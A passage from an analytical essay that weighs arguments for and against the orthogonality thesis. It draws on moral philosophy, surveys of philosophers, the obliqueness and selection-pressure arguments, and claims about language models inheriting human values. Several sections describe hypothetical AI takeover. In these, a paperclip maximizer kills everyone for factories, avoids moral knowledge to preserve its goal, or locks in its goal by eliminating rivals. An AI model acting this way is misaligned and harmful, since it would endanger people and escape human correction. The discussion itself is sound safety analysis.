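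A correlation of −0.07 means that differences in intelligence account for about 0.5 per cent of the variation in psychopathy. If both follow a bell curve, a person of above-average intelligence has a 52 per cent chance of being below average in psychopathy, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship. Overall scores may also hide components of psychopathy that relate to intelligence differently.

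The gap is much larger for executive function, a group of skills that includes planning and self-control. Across 39 studies with 4,589 participants, antisocial groups scored 0.62 standard deviations lower on tests of these skills than comparison groups. With a gap that large, a random member of an antisocial group would score lower than a random member of a comparison group about two times in three. The evidence was inconsistent on whether antisocial people do worse on these tests specifically or on tests of mental ability in general.

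This larger gap fits Railton's description of psychopaths, but it may reflect poor self-control rather than different goals. A man with poor self-control might hit someone he has no settled wish to hurt. Better self-control would improve his behaviour without changing what he cares about, but it would make a patient poisoner more dangerous. The correlations also don't show what causes what, and they concern antisocial traits and behaviour, not ordinary decency such as keeping promises or helping strangers.

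### Aaronson's argument from education

Aaronson argues from history. If the practical version of the orthogonality thesis were true, he says, education and knowledge could not improve people morally. They would only help people pursue the values they already had, good or bad. He rejects the practical version because he believes that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, widening their sympathies and contributing to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He grants that there are exceptions. For example, he thinks the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, had not been educated.

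He calls the Second World War a "gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of the thesis. In his view, most of the professors who supported the Nazis were mediocre, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. He thinks the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people.

The Second World War is a poor test. Many of the scientists who helped the Allies were Jewish, and Nazi persecution would have driven them out whatever their political views. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, so their victory was not simply a victory for the more moral side.

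Not everyone accepts what Aaronson says about education either. In the discussion of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a commenter wrote that they had never realized academics think college makes students more ethical, and called this a hypothesis worth testing. Even if the academics are right, education does more than make people capable. Teachers set an example and reward or punish behaviour, and schools bring together children who might otherwise never meet. Any of these could improve pupils' values even if intelligence had no effect on values. The equivalent in AI development would be the care developers put into training, which the training claim holds constant.

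Knowledge can also improve people's behaviour by informing concerns they already have. A person who dislikes cruelty may oppose slavery after learning how slaves live. A paperclip maximizer could learn the same facts, but without a dislike of cruelty it would have no such reason to oppose slavery.

### How strong the connection would have to be

None of this refutes the possibility claim, which requires only one amoral design at each level of capability. Aaronson accepts that claim, and Railton doesn't deny it. Railton's hypothesis is a greater threat to the other three claims. If removing an AI's moral sensitivity damaged its problem-solving, an amoral AI would be harder to build than an equally capable moral one, contrary to the no-extra-cost claim. If more capable AIs also tended to be more moral, the independence claim would be false for AIs that learn in this way. The training claim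 would be false only if that tendency were strong enough to make good goals nearly certain.

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the connection. Suppose that half of all AIs of average capability have good goals, and that capability and the quality of goals follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*. An AI that is five standard deviations above average in capability then has good goals with probability

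> Φ( 5*r* / √(1 − *r*²) )

| Correlation between capability and good goals | Chance that the highly capable AI has good goals |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 64% |
| 0.13 | 74% |
| 0.30 | 94% |
| 0.50 | 99.8% |

The first two correlations are as strong as those for psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder in people. Even the weakest correlation would raise the chance that a very capable AI has good goals from 50 to 64 per cent, which would make the independence claim misleading for such AIs. But building a superintelligence with a 64 per cent chance of good goals would still be reckless.

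In this model, any positive correlation makes good goals nearly certain at a high enough level of capability. That would contradict the training claim if greater capability were the cause. But with a correlation of 0.07, an AI would have to be 33 standard deviations above average for the chance of good goals to reach 99 per cent. Nobody has observed people that far from the average, and the trend could level off or reverse long before that point. The figures also come from humans, who mostly share the same social instincts, so the correlation among AIs could be much stronger, or there might be none.

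## Whether knowing moral truths would motivate a superintelligence

The connection that Railton proposes would make a moral superintelligence more likely, but some views about the nature of morality seem to make one certain. If there are moral truths, and nobody can know them without wanting to act on them, an AI that outthinks every philosopher should want to do the right thing. Dung credits this argument to Häggström. It goes roughly as follows:

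1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence would know these truths (the denial of moral scepticism).
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has some motivation to do it (moral internalism).
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right.

If the premises are all true, no superintelligence could be wholly indifferent to morality. One that cared only about paperclips would therefore be impossible, contrary to the possibility claim.

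Moral realism alone doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be motivated by the moral truths it knew. A realist can believe that torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and also that some torturers know this and don't care. The orthogonality thesis is also compatible with realism. According to Arbital, a paperclip maximizer that takes someone apart for raw material never considers the value of human life, so it isn't disagreeing with that person about it. Its success therefore wouldn't be evidence about whether making paperclips is as worthwhile as helping people.

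### Hume on belief and desire

Hume thought beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Similarly, an AI that believed killing was wrong would be unmoved unless it already wanted to avoid doing wrong. If Hume was right, and moral judgements are ordinary beliefs, premise 3 is false.

Bostrom noted that Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis, but he didn't want the thesis to depend on it. He described three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own.

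First, the agent might have a stronger competing desire. A moral belief could make an AI somewhat reluctant to kill, but its desire for paperclips could outweigh that reluctance. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, the most direct statement of the realist case, gives two answers. The first is that developers train AIs and cannot simply install a desire of their choosing. This is a fair point about how people build AIs, but it doesn't show that an agent with such a desire is impossible. The second is that people can overcome instincts such as disgust by reflecting on them, so an AI that had experienced pleasure could come to see that it was more worth producing than paperclips. But people who overcome their disgust usually do so because they care about something else, such as fairness. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no other concern of this kind.

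Second, high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Fully grasping some moral facts could require a faculty that prediction and planning don't. One reader of the essay, who was sympathetic to realism, worried that an AI unable to feel pleasure or suffering would have no access to the moral facts. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's argument, points out that he claims only that a superintelligence might lack true beliefs in the areas where we would like it to have them. That is harder to refute than the claim that it would have no true beliefs at all.

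Third, an AI might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. *Superintelligence 9* says this is possible but hard to imagine. This reply is the least useful of the three, because even the simple planning programs that support the possibility claim have forecasts, which work much like beliefs, and a score for outcomes, which works much like a desire.

### Whether an AI must learn moral truths to outwit people

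*The domain of orthogonality* argues that Bostrom's second reply covers fewer cases than it seems to. According to the paper, people would try hard to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, so the AI would have to predict what they would do. Because human behaviour depends partly on morality, the AI would have to learn the moral truths that guide people in order to predict them well. If those truths motivate whoever understands them, the AI would abandon its plan.

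The essay assumes without argument that moral truths are motivating. It also lists three exceptions in which an AI wouldn't need to predict people: when its project is too small for anyone to notice, when nobody would notice the harm until it was too late, and when it is so powerful that people's reactions make no difference. The third exception is a large one because a superintelligence might well be that powerful.

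A more basic problem is that predicting people requires knowing what they believe about morality, which is different from knowing what is morally true. An atheist, for example, can predict when Catholics will go to Mass. If a moral truth influences people only through their beliefs about it, an AI could learn those beliefs and treat them as facts about human psychology. The essay concedes that implicit knowledge of moral truths might not be motivating.

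### Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, the pain hurts him as much as it would on any other day, and he minds it. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on a Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be worse, that he will feel it himself, and that the names of the days are arbitrary.

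Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because his thesis is only about skill at prediction and planning. The man could be brilliant at both and still fail to respond to what some philosophers call objective reasons, which might make him irrational but not unintelligent.

*The domain of orthogonality* argues that a man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays would be bad at pursuing some goals, such as suffering as little as possible over his whole life. He would accept 20 hours of pain on Tuesday to avoid one hour on each of the other six days, which would raise his weekly total from 6 hours to 20. This is true, but it shows only that minimizing his total suffering isn't really his goal, and he is very good at minimizing his suffering on the other six days.

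A man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has one practical weakness, which is that his preferences change when Tuesday comes. On Monday he would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning, with the pain about to start, he might pay to move it back. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't have this problem, since it wants the same thing every day.

The realist essay uses Parfit's example to argue against the orthogonality thesis. It claims that the man, if he were fully rational, would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

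One reader replied that Parfit was instead attacking the theory that being rational only means acting on consistent beliefs and preferences. The man is consistent and well informed, so he counts as rational under that theory, a conclusion Parfit thought was absurd. The example only works if someone can reason well from true beliefs and still want something senseless. If so, it supports Bostrom. More intelligence would not correct the man's preference, because he hasn't missed any facts or made any reasoning mistakes.

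Another reader made the distinction more general. Procedural rationality, which is roughly what people mean by intelligence, involves weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, while substantive rationality, which is closer to wisdom, involves responding correctly to reasons. The essayist answered that good reasoning not only makes beliefs consistent but also lets people grasp new truths about what is worth wanting. Much of the dispute depends on whether this is true. If it is, a superintelligence would have more than skill at planning, but a machine with only that skill might still be possible.

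### Dung's reply about amoralists

Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. He uses the figure of the amoralist, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements while remaining "utterly indifferent" to them. An amoralist could be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but feels no inclination to follow any of it. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples.

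Amoralists look like a counterexample to internalism. Internalists usually reply that such a person could exist but wouldn't be sincerely judging anything to be wrong. Perhaps when she calls an act wrong she means only that other people call it wrong, or perhaps she hasn't mastered the concept.

On this reading, internalism defines what counts as a moral judgement but doesn't predict what anyone will do. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

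His reply shows that "knowing moral truths" is ambiguous in the original argument. It could mean being able to answer moral questions correctly. A superintelligence could probably do that if there are correct answers, but so can the amoralist, who isn't moved by them. It could also mean making sincere moral judgements, which for an internalist requires being motivated. Premise 3 is then true by definition, but premise 2 assumes that the superintelligence has moral motives, which the argument was supposed to prove.

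Arbital distinguishes two views called internalism. On the more common modern view, people who call an act right are saying, among other things, that it motivates them. This is compatible with a paperclip maximizer, which need not call anything right. The other view, which Arbital calls universalist moral internalism, is that whatever is right must motivate every being that understands it. This view contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

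A universalist could say that a paperclip maximizer isn't truly intelligent, or doesn't truly understand morality, even if it can predict exactly what people will say about right and wrong. Neither description would make the machine less powerful. To reach a conclusion that matters for safety, a universalist would have to argue that the machine's indifference to morality makes it worse at some practical task. Railton's proposal about learning is an argument of this kind, but it depends on evidence about how minds develop, not on the definition of a moral judgement.

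### Having a moral motive and acting on it

Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that a superintelligence has some motivation to act well. People often have such a motivation but do something else. For example, a man may believe he ought to visit his sick aunt, feel motivated to go, and still stay home to watch football.

Suppose an AI could make a trillion extra paperclips by seizing the world's factories, and that this would kill all eight billion people. An AI that wants paperclips but also has a moral motive will hold back only if it values each life at more than 125 paperclips. Internalism doesn't require the moral motive to be that strong, so an AI that valued a life at three paperclips would satisfy premise 3 and still kill everyone. Concluding that a superintelligence would be safe requires another premise, that moral motives always outweigh conflicting ones, which is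 a much stronger claim than internalism.

Many internalists don't accept that moral judgements always motivate. Dung describes a weaker view, conditional internalism, on which a moral judgement motivates people only if they meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Philosophers have good reason to add such a condition, since someone with severe depression, for example, can be convinced that they ought to act but have no will to do it. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal. If being practically rational includes responding to moral reasons, then whether a superintelligence would be practically rational is again the question at issue.

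An AI might also deliberately avoid moral knowledge. If a paperclip maximizer suspected that studying ethics would make it care about people, it would have a reason not to study it, just as Gandhi has a reason to refuse the pill. So premise 2 could be false even if there are moral truths to find, although this reason might come too late for an AI that learned about ethics in training.

### The comparison with mathematics

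The realist essay's best argument for premise 2 is a comparison with mathematics. An AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody discovers such truths by examining physical objects. If an AI can reach them by reasoning, the essay argues, it should be able to reach moral truths too. The essay accepts that a genius who makes paperclips is imaginable, but compares this to imagining a genius who rejects evolution. Such a person is possible, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution because it can reason well about everything.

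Several readers challenged the comparison, and one brought up Euclid's geometry. For centuries, mathematicians thought it obvious that two lines parallel to a third must be parallel to each other, but they later found consistent geometries in which this is false. Someone who assumes that happiness is good and suffering is bad can derive much of human morality, but an intelligent being that starts from different assumptions might derive another consistent system. A superintelligence could work out the consequences of both systems and still have no reason to adopt ours.

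Another reader compared possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a fully consistent outlook. Reasoning moves a thinker along a strand towards the nearest centre. If the true outlook looks no different from its consistent rivals, a thinker who starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it. This reader is a moral realist and thinks people can know moral truths because they have good starting points as well as intelligence.

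Practical work also corrects mathematical mistakes in a way it doesn't correct moral ones. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would hinder an AI whatever its goal, but an AI that wrongly believed that suffering doesn't matter might still make just as many paperclips.

The comparison doesn't support premise 3, because an AI that knows calculus need not want to do calculus. The essayist recognizes that the premise needs a separate argument and proposes that seeing a preference as irrational can itself be a motive to drop it. Readers replied that psychopaths can know what morality requires and ignore it. The essayist answered that most people suffer from weakness of will, while a fully rational AI would not, and that clever psychopaths at least care about their own suffering. But weakness of will means failing to do what one has decided is best, and many psychopaths don't seem to be trying to do what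 is right.

Another objection concerns what the moral truths would be. If people of average intelligence can see them, it is puzzling that people disagree so much. If only a superintelligence can see them, nobody can be sure that they match what people now value. The essay accepts this consequence and argues that if killing us were objectively good, we should be killed. Dung agrees that we probably ought not to resist in such a case. So a perfectly moral AI would not necessarily be aligned, in the sense of doing what its designers intended.

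The essay's conclusion is more modest than the deduction. Its writer puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 per cent and the probability of the orthogonality thesis near 50 per cent, and agrees in the comments that an agent could in theory have absurd values. The writer claims that intelligence normally leads to good values, much as being good at reasoning normally makes someone good at chess. Like Railton's proposal, this counts against the independence claim but not against the possibility claim.

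Small doubts about each step of the argument can leave a large doubt about the whole. Suppose someone is 85 per cent sure of realism. If realism is true, they think there is an 80 per cent chance that a superintelligence would know the moral truths. If it did, they give an 80 per cent chance that this knowledge would motivate it, and if so, an 80 per cent chance that this motive would outweigh its others. Their confidence in the whole argument should be 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 44 per cent. Given the amoralist, 80 per cent seems too high for the last two steps. At 30 per cent each, the total falls to about 6 per cent.

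### What surveys of philosophers show

The premises have support among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. Dung cites their answers to the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. The percentages include those who only lean towards a view.

| View among metaethicists, 2020 | Share |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% |
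| Moral internalism | 41.18% |
| Moral externalism (moral judgements need not motivate) | 44.80% |

The survey had no question on moral scepticism, which Dung says plays only a minor role in current debates.

Philosophers in general are also divided on internalism. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* reports that of 1,429 respondents, 41 per cent leaned towards internalism and 39 per cent towards externalism, while 12 per cent were undecided and 6 per cent found the question too unclear to answer. Opinion may be moving away from internalism. In a comparable group of departments, internalism's share fell from 35 to 30 per cent between 2009 and 2020, while externalism's rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

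The argument needs both realism and internalism, and from the separate totals we can tell only that between 7 and 41 per cent of metaethicists accept both. If the two views were unrelated, the share would be about 27 per cent (0.6535 × 0.4118). But realists are more likely than others to be externalists. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* gives a correlation of 0.194 between realism and externalism among the 931 philosophers in the 2009 survey. If the correlation was the same among metaethicists in 2020, about 22 per cent of them accepted both views. Fewer still would accept the strong internalism that the argument requires, because the survey question didn't separate it from weaker kinds.

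An estimate published online, based on the public answers to the 2009 survey, is that 66 per cent of philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis. The survey had no question about the thesis, which Bostrom didn't name until 2012. The estimate instead counts everyone who accepted both realism and internalism as rejecting the thesis, and everyone else with a definite view on these questions as accepting it.

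The method can go wrong in both directions. A realist who is also an internalist can accept the thesis, for instance by holding that moral motives can lose to stronger ones, or that internalism is true only of humans. Many philosophers probably had only humans in mind when they answered. Conversely, someone can reject realism or internalism and still reject the thesis. The philosopher Nick Land, for example, argues against it because he thinks the only real purposes are drives such as survival and acquiring resources, an argument that does not depend on moral truth. The calculation also leaves out everyone without a definite view on these questions, and there is no reason to assume they would divide in the same way as the rest. The person who made the estimate agreed with readers who raised objections like these, and said the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent.

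## Whether learning and competition favour some goals over others

Goals could depend on intelligence even if there are no moral truths to discover. An agent has to frame its goals using the concepts it has, which change as it learns. Competition may also drive out agents whose goals slow them down. Either process could make some goals much more common than others among the capable agents that actually arise, although those goals need not be good for people and a paperclip maximizer would still be possible.

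### What "paperclip" means after a change of physics

Suppose an AI starts with an everyday picture of the world as a collection of solid objects, and wants as many paperclips as possible. Then it learns that matter consists of atoms. Its new theory mentions only atoms and forces, so the AI needs a rule *T* that translates a description of atoms into a description of objects. It can then score outcomes by

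> U_new(arrangement of atoms) = U_old( *T*(arrangement of atoms) )

Any sensible rule for what counts as a paperclip works for ordinary ones. A one-gram steel clip contains about 10^22 atoms, and it is still a paperclip if a few of them rub off. But the AI can also make things that nobody has made before. One rule might require a paperclip to hold two sheets of office paper, while another might count any piece of metal of the right shape, whatever its size. Both rules cover every paperclip in every office, but the second also counts a clip-shaped speck of 1,000 atoms. The steel in one office clip would be enough for 10^19 of these specks, so the AI would make usable clips under the first rule and metal dust under the second. The AI's old goal doesn't settle which rule is right, because the AI had no concept of atoms when it acquired that goal.

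A goal can rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. Suppose an AI wants the largest possible number of paperclips to exist at the same moment. In Newton's physics, all observers agree about which events happen at the same moment, but in Einstein's, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Two observers who pass each other at 30 kilometres per second, along the line to a factory 100 light years away, disagree by nearly four days about what is happening at the factory "now". If the factory makes a million paperclips a day, their counts differ by almost four million. The AI could adopt one observer's count, or count all the paperclips that ever exist, but it would have no reason from physics to prefer either.

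Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this problem to argue against the no-extra-cost claim in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic concepts, and they express their goals in those concepts, so their goals tend to differ from those of less intelligent agents. Taylor suggests that paperclips are most relevant to minds of about human intelligence and become a less natural category as intelligence rises.

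An ideal translation would preserve the whole structure of the old theory and only add detail. Taylor compares real changes of theory to discovering that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, so that the old floor plan fits the new one only if you distort it. Finding the translation that distorts the old theory least requires a way to measure distortion, and Taylor argues that choosing one is more like a preference than a question of rationality.

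The discussion *which values are stable under ontology* includes the objection that new concepts leave a person's values unchanged and only reveal what they were. In its example, a person loses their faith in God. If they had valued faith for its own sake, they would have refused to change their mind. If they had valued a sense of spiritual purpose, they can now pursue that directly. And if they had wanted an accurate picture of the world, they have got closer to it.

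That is plausible for many human cases, but it assumes there was already a fact about what the agent valued. In the paperclip example, both rules fit everything the AI did before it learned about atoms. If it now makes specks, one can say it wanted specks all along, but if it had made full-sized clips instead, one could have said the same about them.

The change may still be small from a human point of view. Whichever rule the AI adopts, it goes on making paperclips of some kind, and nothing in atomic theory would lead it to care about people. An AI devoted to human welfare has the same problem, since it might have to decide whether a computer simulation of a person counts as a person. So learning new concepts is a reason to expect goals, including good ones, to shift, but not to improve.

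### Neither independent nor convergent

Taylor's wider claim, the obliqueness thesis, is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving all agents the same ones. Taylor therefore rejects both the view that intelligence has no bearing on goals and what Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

Taylor takes the no-extra-cost claim to imply that

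> length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

where "length" means the length of the computer code. This fails if a goal can reuse parts of the mind that has it. Suppose a mind works largely by finding algebraic patterns, and a love of algebraic elegance would take 10,000 bits to write from scratch. If the mind already contains 9,000 of those bits, the goal adds only 1,000. A love of paperclips that also took 10,000 bits might add all of them. If shorter programs are more likely to arise, such a mind is more likely to love elegance.

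This is a good argument against the independence claim. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's version, which was that a goal adds no *extra* difficulty, because an advantage for elegance as a goal doesn't make paperclips any harder to pursue.

Taylor also argues that preferences become more consistent as intelligence increases. Simple agents can't carry out the calculations of ideal decision theory, and rivals can exploit a clever agent whose preferences contradict one another. But consistency restricts only the form of an agent's goals, so it doesn't rule out a paperclip maximizer, whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

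Another argument is that behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from values. A farmer might think a wet year and a dry year equally likely. Rice would be worth 10 to her in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while wheat would be worth 8 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. Rice is therefore worth 5 on average and wheat 4, so she plants rice. Her neighbour thinks a wet year twice as likely as a dry one, but values any wet-year harvest half as much as she does. For him, rice is worth 2/3 × 5, or about 3.3, and wheat 1/3 × 8, or about 2.7. The ratio is still 5 to 4, so he plants rice too. The two farmers would agree on every such choice, even though their beliefs and values differ.

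Taylor infers that values probably depend on intelligence because beliefs plainly do, but regards this argument as weaker than the one from consistency. It has little force for a planning program that stores its forecasts and scores separately, since an engineer can inspect the program and see that they are separate. It is more relevant to brains and trained neural networks, where nobody has found such a clean division.

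Taylor uses logical induction as a model of how values might change. Logical induction is a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Different versions of the method can settle on different probabilities for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. But those probabilities still shift before they settle, as the method makes them consistent with its other results. Similarly, two agents could both change their values through reflection and still end up with different ones.

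Taylor also warns that an AI made from separate belief and goal modules may not stay that way. With enough computing power, a search inside the AI could find a process with aims of its own, which could then take control. One reader was confident that designers could build something like an immune system against such processes. If they can't, the AI's stated goal would be a poor guide to its behaviour, and the process that took over would have no particular reason to be kind.

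Taylor's rough guess at how far goals and intelligence are from being independent is "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, though it is "unclear what question" this answers. A reader guessed 60 degrees. There is no agreed way to measure the angle, so these figures are only intuitions.

A reader also objected that alignment would matter just as much on this view, as long as superintelligences could end up with different values and only some were good. Taylor disagreed, arguing that people would have less influence on the outcome and that their values would reach the far future only in translation. Taylor thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people already have.

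### Land's case for convergence on intelligence

Nick Land expects goals to converge. Bostrom treats survival, resources and better cognition as instrumental goals, but Land considers them the only final goals that matter, with greater intelligence as the highest. Land opposes the view that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence" (his wording, quoted by Pollack in *Of Machines and Monkeys*). He thinks that values grow out of the process that makes an agent intelligent, and that nature has produced final values only by exaggerating instrumental goals.

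In Land's version of the story about Gandhi and the pill, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. The usual argument for goal preservation assumes that an agent can predict the effect of a change, so Gandhi can't use it to decide. He could still refuse, or wait for a pill he understood better. Land answers that agents who refuse will lose to agents who accept.

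*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by lumpenspace, develops this answer. It fully concedes the possibility claim and agrees that an AI can understand human morality without adopting it. But it argues that among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete in complex environments, those whose goals favour intelligence, keeping options open and understanding the world have a systematic advantage.

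A paperclip maximizer in such a world would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, and go on caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of its training. It would also have to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive, while defending itself against rivals that want capability for its own sake.

As evidence, lumpenspace points out that evolution gave people a drive for status and an urge to explore the next valley, and they went on to develop category theory and space rockets. This shows that intelligence can broaden drives. It is weaker evidence that drives broaden towards intelligence in particular, since, as the essay notes, people also build monasteries and ruin their lives over chess. It also mentions birth control, which people use to prevent the reproduction that evolution selected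 for. That example shouldn't reassure a developer who hopes that an AI will keep the goals it was trained to have.

The winners of this competition would not be good for people either. The essay states that "no love for humans follows". Land goes further and has cheered on an imaginary AI that turns the solar system into computing machinery.

### How much a narrow goal would cost

Several readers replied that the orthogonality thesis does not rule out selection. They said it concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and that competition obviously makes some goals more likely than others. They are right about the possibility claim and the no-extra-cost claim. The independence claim is more open to the objection, because it implies that the capable agents around us will have much the same mixture of goals as the less capable ones. One defender of the essay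 said that people often use the thesis in that way, bringing it up whenever someone suggests that an AI might develop complex and interesting goals.

Instrumental reasoning removes much of the difference between the competitors because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a capable paperclip maximizer will study physics to help it make paperclips. It could even postpone making them until near the end of the universe. The essay accepts that such an agent can do science "for now", but argues that having to preserve its goal would still put it at a disadvantage.

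Whether that matters depends on the size of the burden and on how long the race lasts, much as in Christiano's worry about efficiency. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and grow exponentially, but one loses a fraction *h* of its growth rate to looking after its goal. By the time its rival has doubled *n* times, its resources relative to the rival's are

> 2^(−*hn*)

Growing from a 100-megawatt data centre to the entire power output of the Sun takes about 62 doublings.

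| Growth rate lost to keeping a narrow goal | Resources relative to the rival after 62 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 1.4% |

At 1 per cent, a paperclip maximizer that began with twice its rival's resources would still be ahead. At 10 per cent, it would need to begin with more than 70 times as much. Nobody knows the real figure, so the selection argument could be decisive or nearly irrelevant. A benevolent AI would bear a similar burden, and probably a larger one, because it would also have to keep people alive and free while it competed. If lumpenspace is right about the burden, competition threatens good goals as well as silly ones.

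Selection may not favour intelligence. One reader pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever, and imagined huge numbers of simple programs that need few resources to reproduce and copy useful tricks from one another. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. We could outpace ants in this way, but software might adapt within hours.

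The strongest objection, by lumpenspace's own account, is lock-in, because a crude goal may need to win only once. An AI that got far enough ahead could eliminate its rivals, and with them the competition that was supposed to weed out its goal. In the essay, lumpenspace replies that ruling alone would still be hard, since the AI would have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, all of which take intelligence. In the comments, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire each dominated their world for a time but didn't escape selection.

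But an AI that needs intelligence to stay in power could value it only as a means to another goal, such as making paperclips. The empires are also a doubtful comparison, because they relied on mortal officials with ambitions of their own, whereas an AI could fill every post with copies of itself. The copies' goals might diverge as they learned different things, so the AI would need a reliable way of checking them. With one, an AI that won power early could keep its goal for a very long time.

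To its credit, the essay lists findings that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets when their concepts change.
- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- Agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat agents that optimize for intelligence in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
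- A single AI locks in a crude goal before selection can act.

The contest between narrow and open-ended agents would be the most direct test. The test of training targets is less useful because few defenders of the thesis expect models to pass it. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, expect training to produce goals that nobody intended. The last finding would come too late to be useful.

### Competition between cheap and flexible designs

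AI designs that need less computation also have an advantage. *orthogonality is expensive* points out that running trained habits usually takes less computation than planning from scratch. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls planning from scratch "direct" and using trained habits "amortized", because an AI that relies on habits does most of the computation in advance, during training.

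A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. A program that examines every possibility four turns ahead must consider 30^4, or 810,000, sequences of moves, while a trained network can suggest a move after a single calculation. But the network's learned habits for winning, like MuZero's model of its games, are of little use if the goal changes.

AIs whose goals are mixed in with their skills therefore have an advantage, because they need fewer resources. The essay on the expense of orthogonality describes full flexibility as one end of a trade-off. Many systems fall in between; for example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used trained networks to guide a search. How steeply the required resources rise with flexibility could determine whether the future contains a few very general AIs or many specialists.

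This kind of selection works against the kind Land describes. In a stable environment, the agent that needs the least computing power has a narrow goal and habits suited to it, and an open-ended desire for intelligence would waste computing power. General intelligence is worth the extra computing power only when circumstances keep changing. Selection for efficiency also doesn't favour good goals over bad ones, since a network that commits fraud can be as efficient as one that detects it, and which one people build depends on who is paying.

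### Whether language models inherit human values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, offers a more hopeful account. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, so they have evolved internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it, and a bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarcer. Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together from such mechanisms. He argues that even seeing is selective, because animals notice dangers and opportunities and ignore most of the rest.

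He thinks any real intelligence must work like this because of the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. With 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. In his view, an agent needs values to decide what to ignore, and an AI that cared only about paperclips would be overwhelmed by possibilities, especially if it tried to remove every obstacle to its plans, including termites and sunspots.

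Heylighen says language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. Because most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, the models learn human values together with human knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong". He says a model asked to design a system for maximizing paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as raw material. Developers then reinforce this tendency by rewarding answers that people like. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

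The frame problem shows that an agent needs a sense of what is relevant to its goal, but not that this sense must include human values. AlphaZero can't examine 10^88 sequences either, but it learned which moves deserve attention from games scored only by their results, and it plays better than any human. Heylighen would say that chess is a tiny niche, and an AI in the open world does need a much broader sense of relevance. Still, a general can win a war without listing every possible obstacle, and a poacher and a gamekeeper can both know a forest well while looking for different things in it.

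Heylighen's account of what models learn from text is also incomplete. He thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts would include criminal plans, but people write thrillers, war histories and confessions. A model that predicts text well has to predict the murderer's next line as well as the detective's. It therefore learns many sets of values, and the context determines which it expresses. Heylighen recognizes part of this problem when he says that developers need to train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions or blackmail notes. This training would be unnecessary if knowledge and good values always came together.

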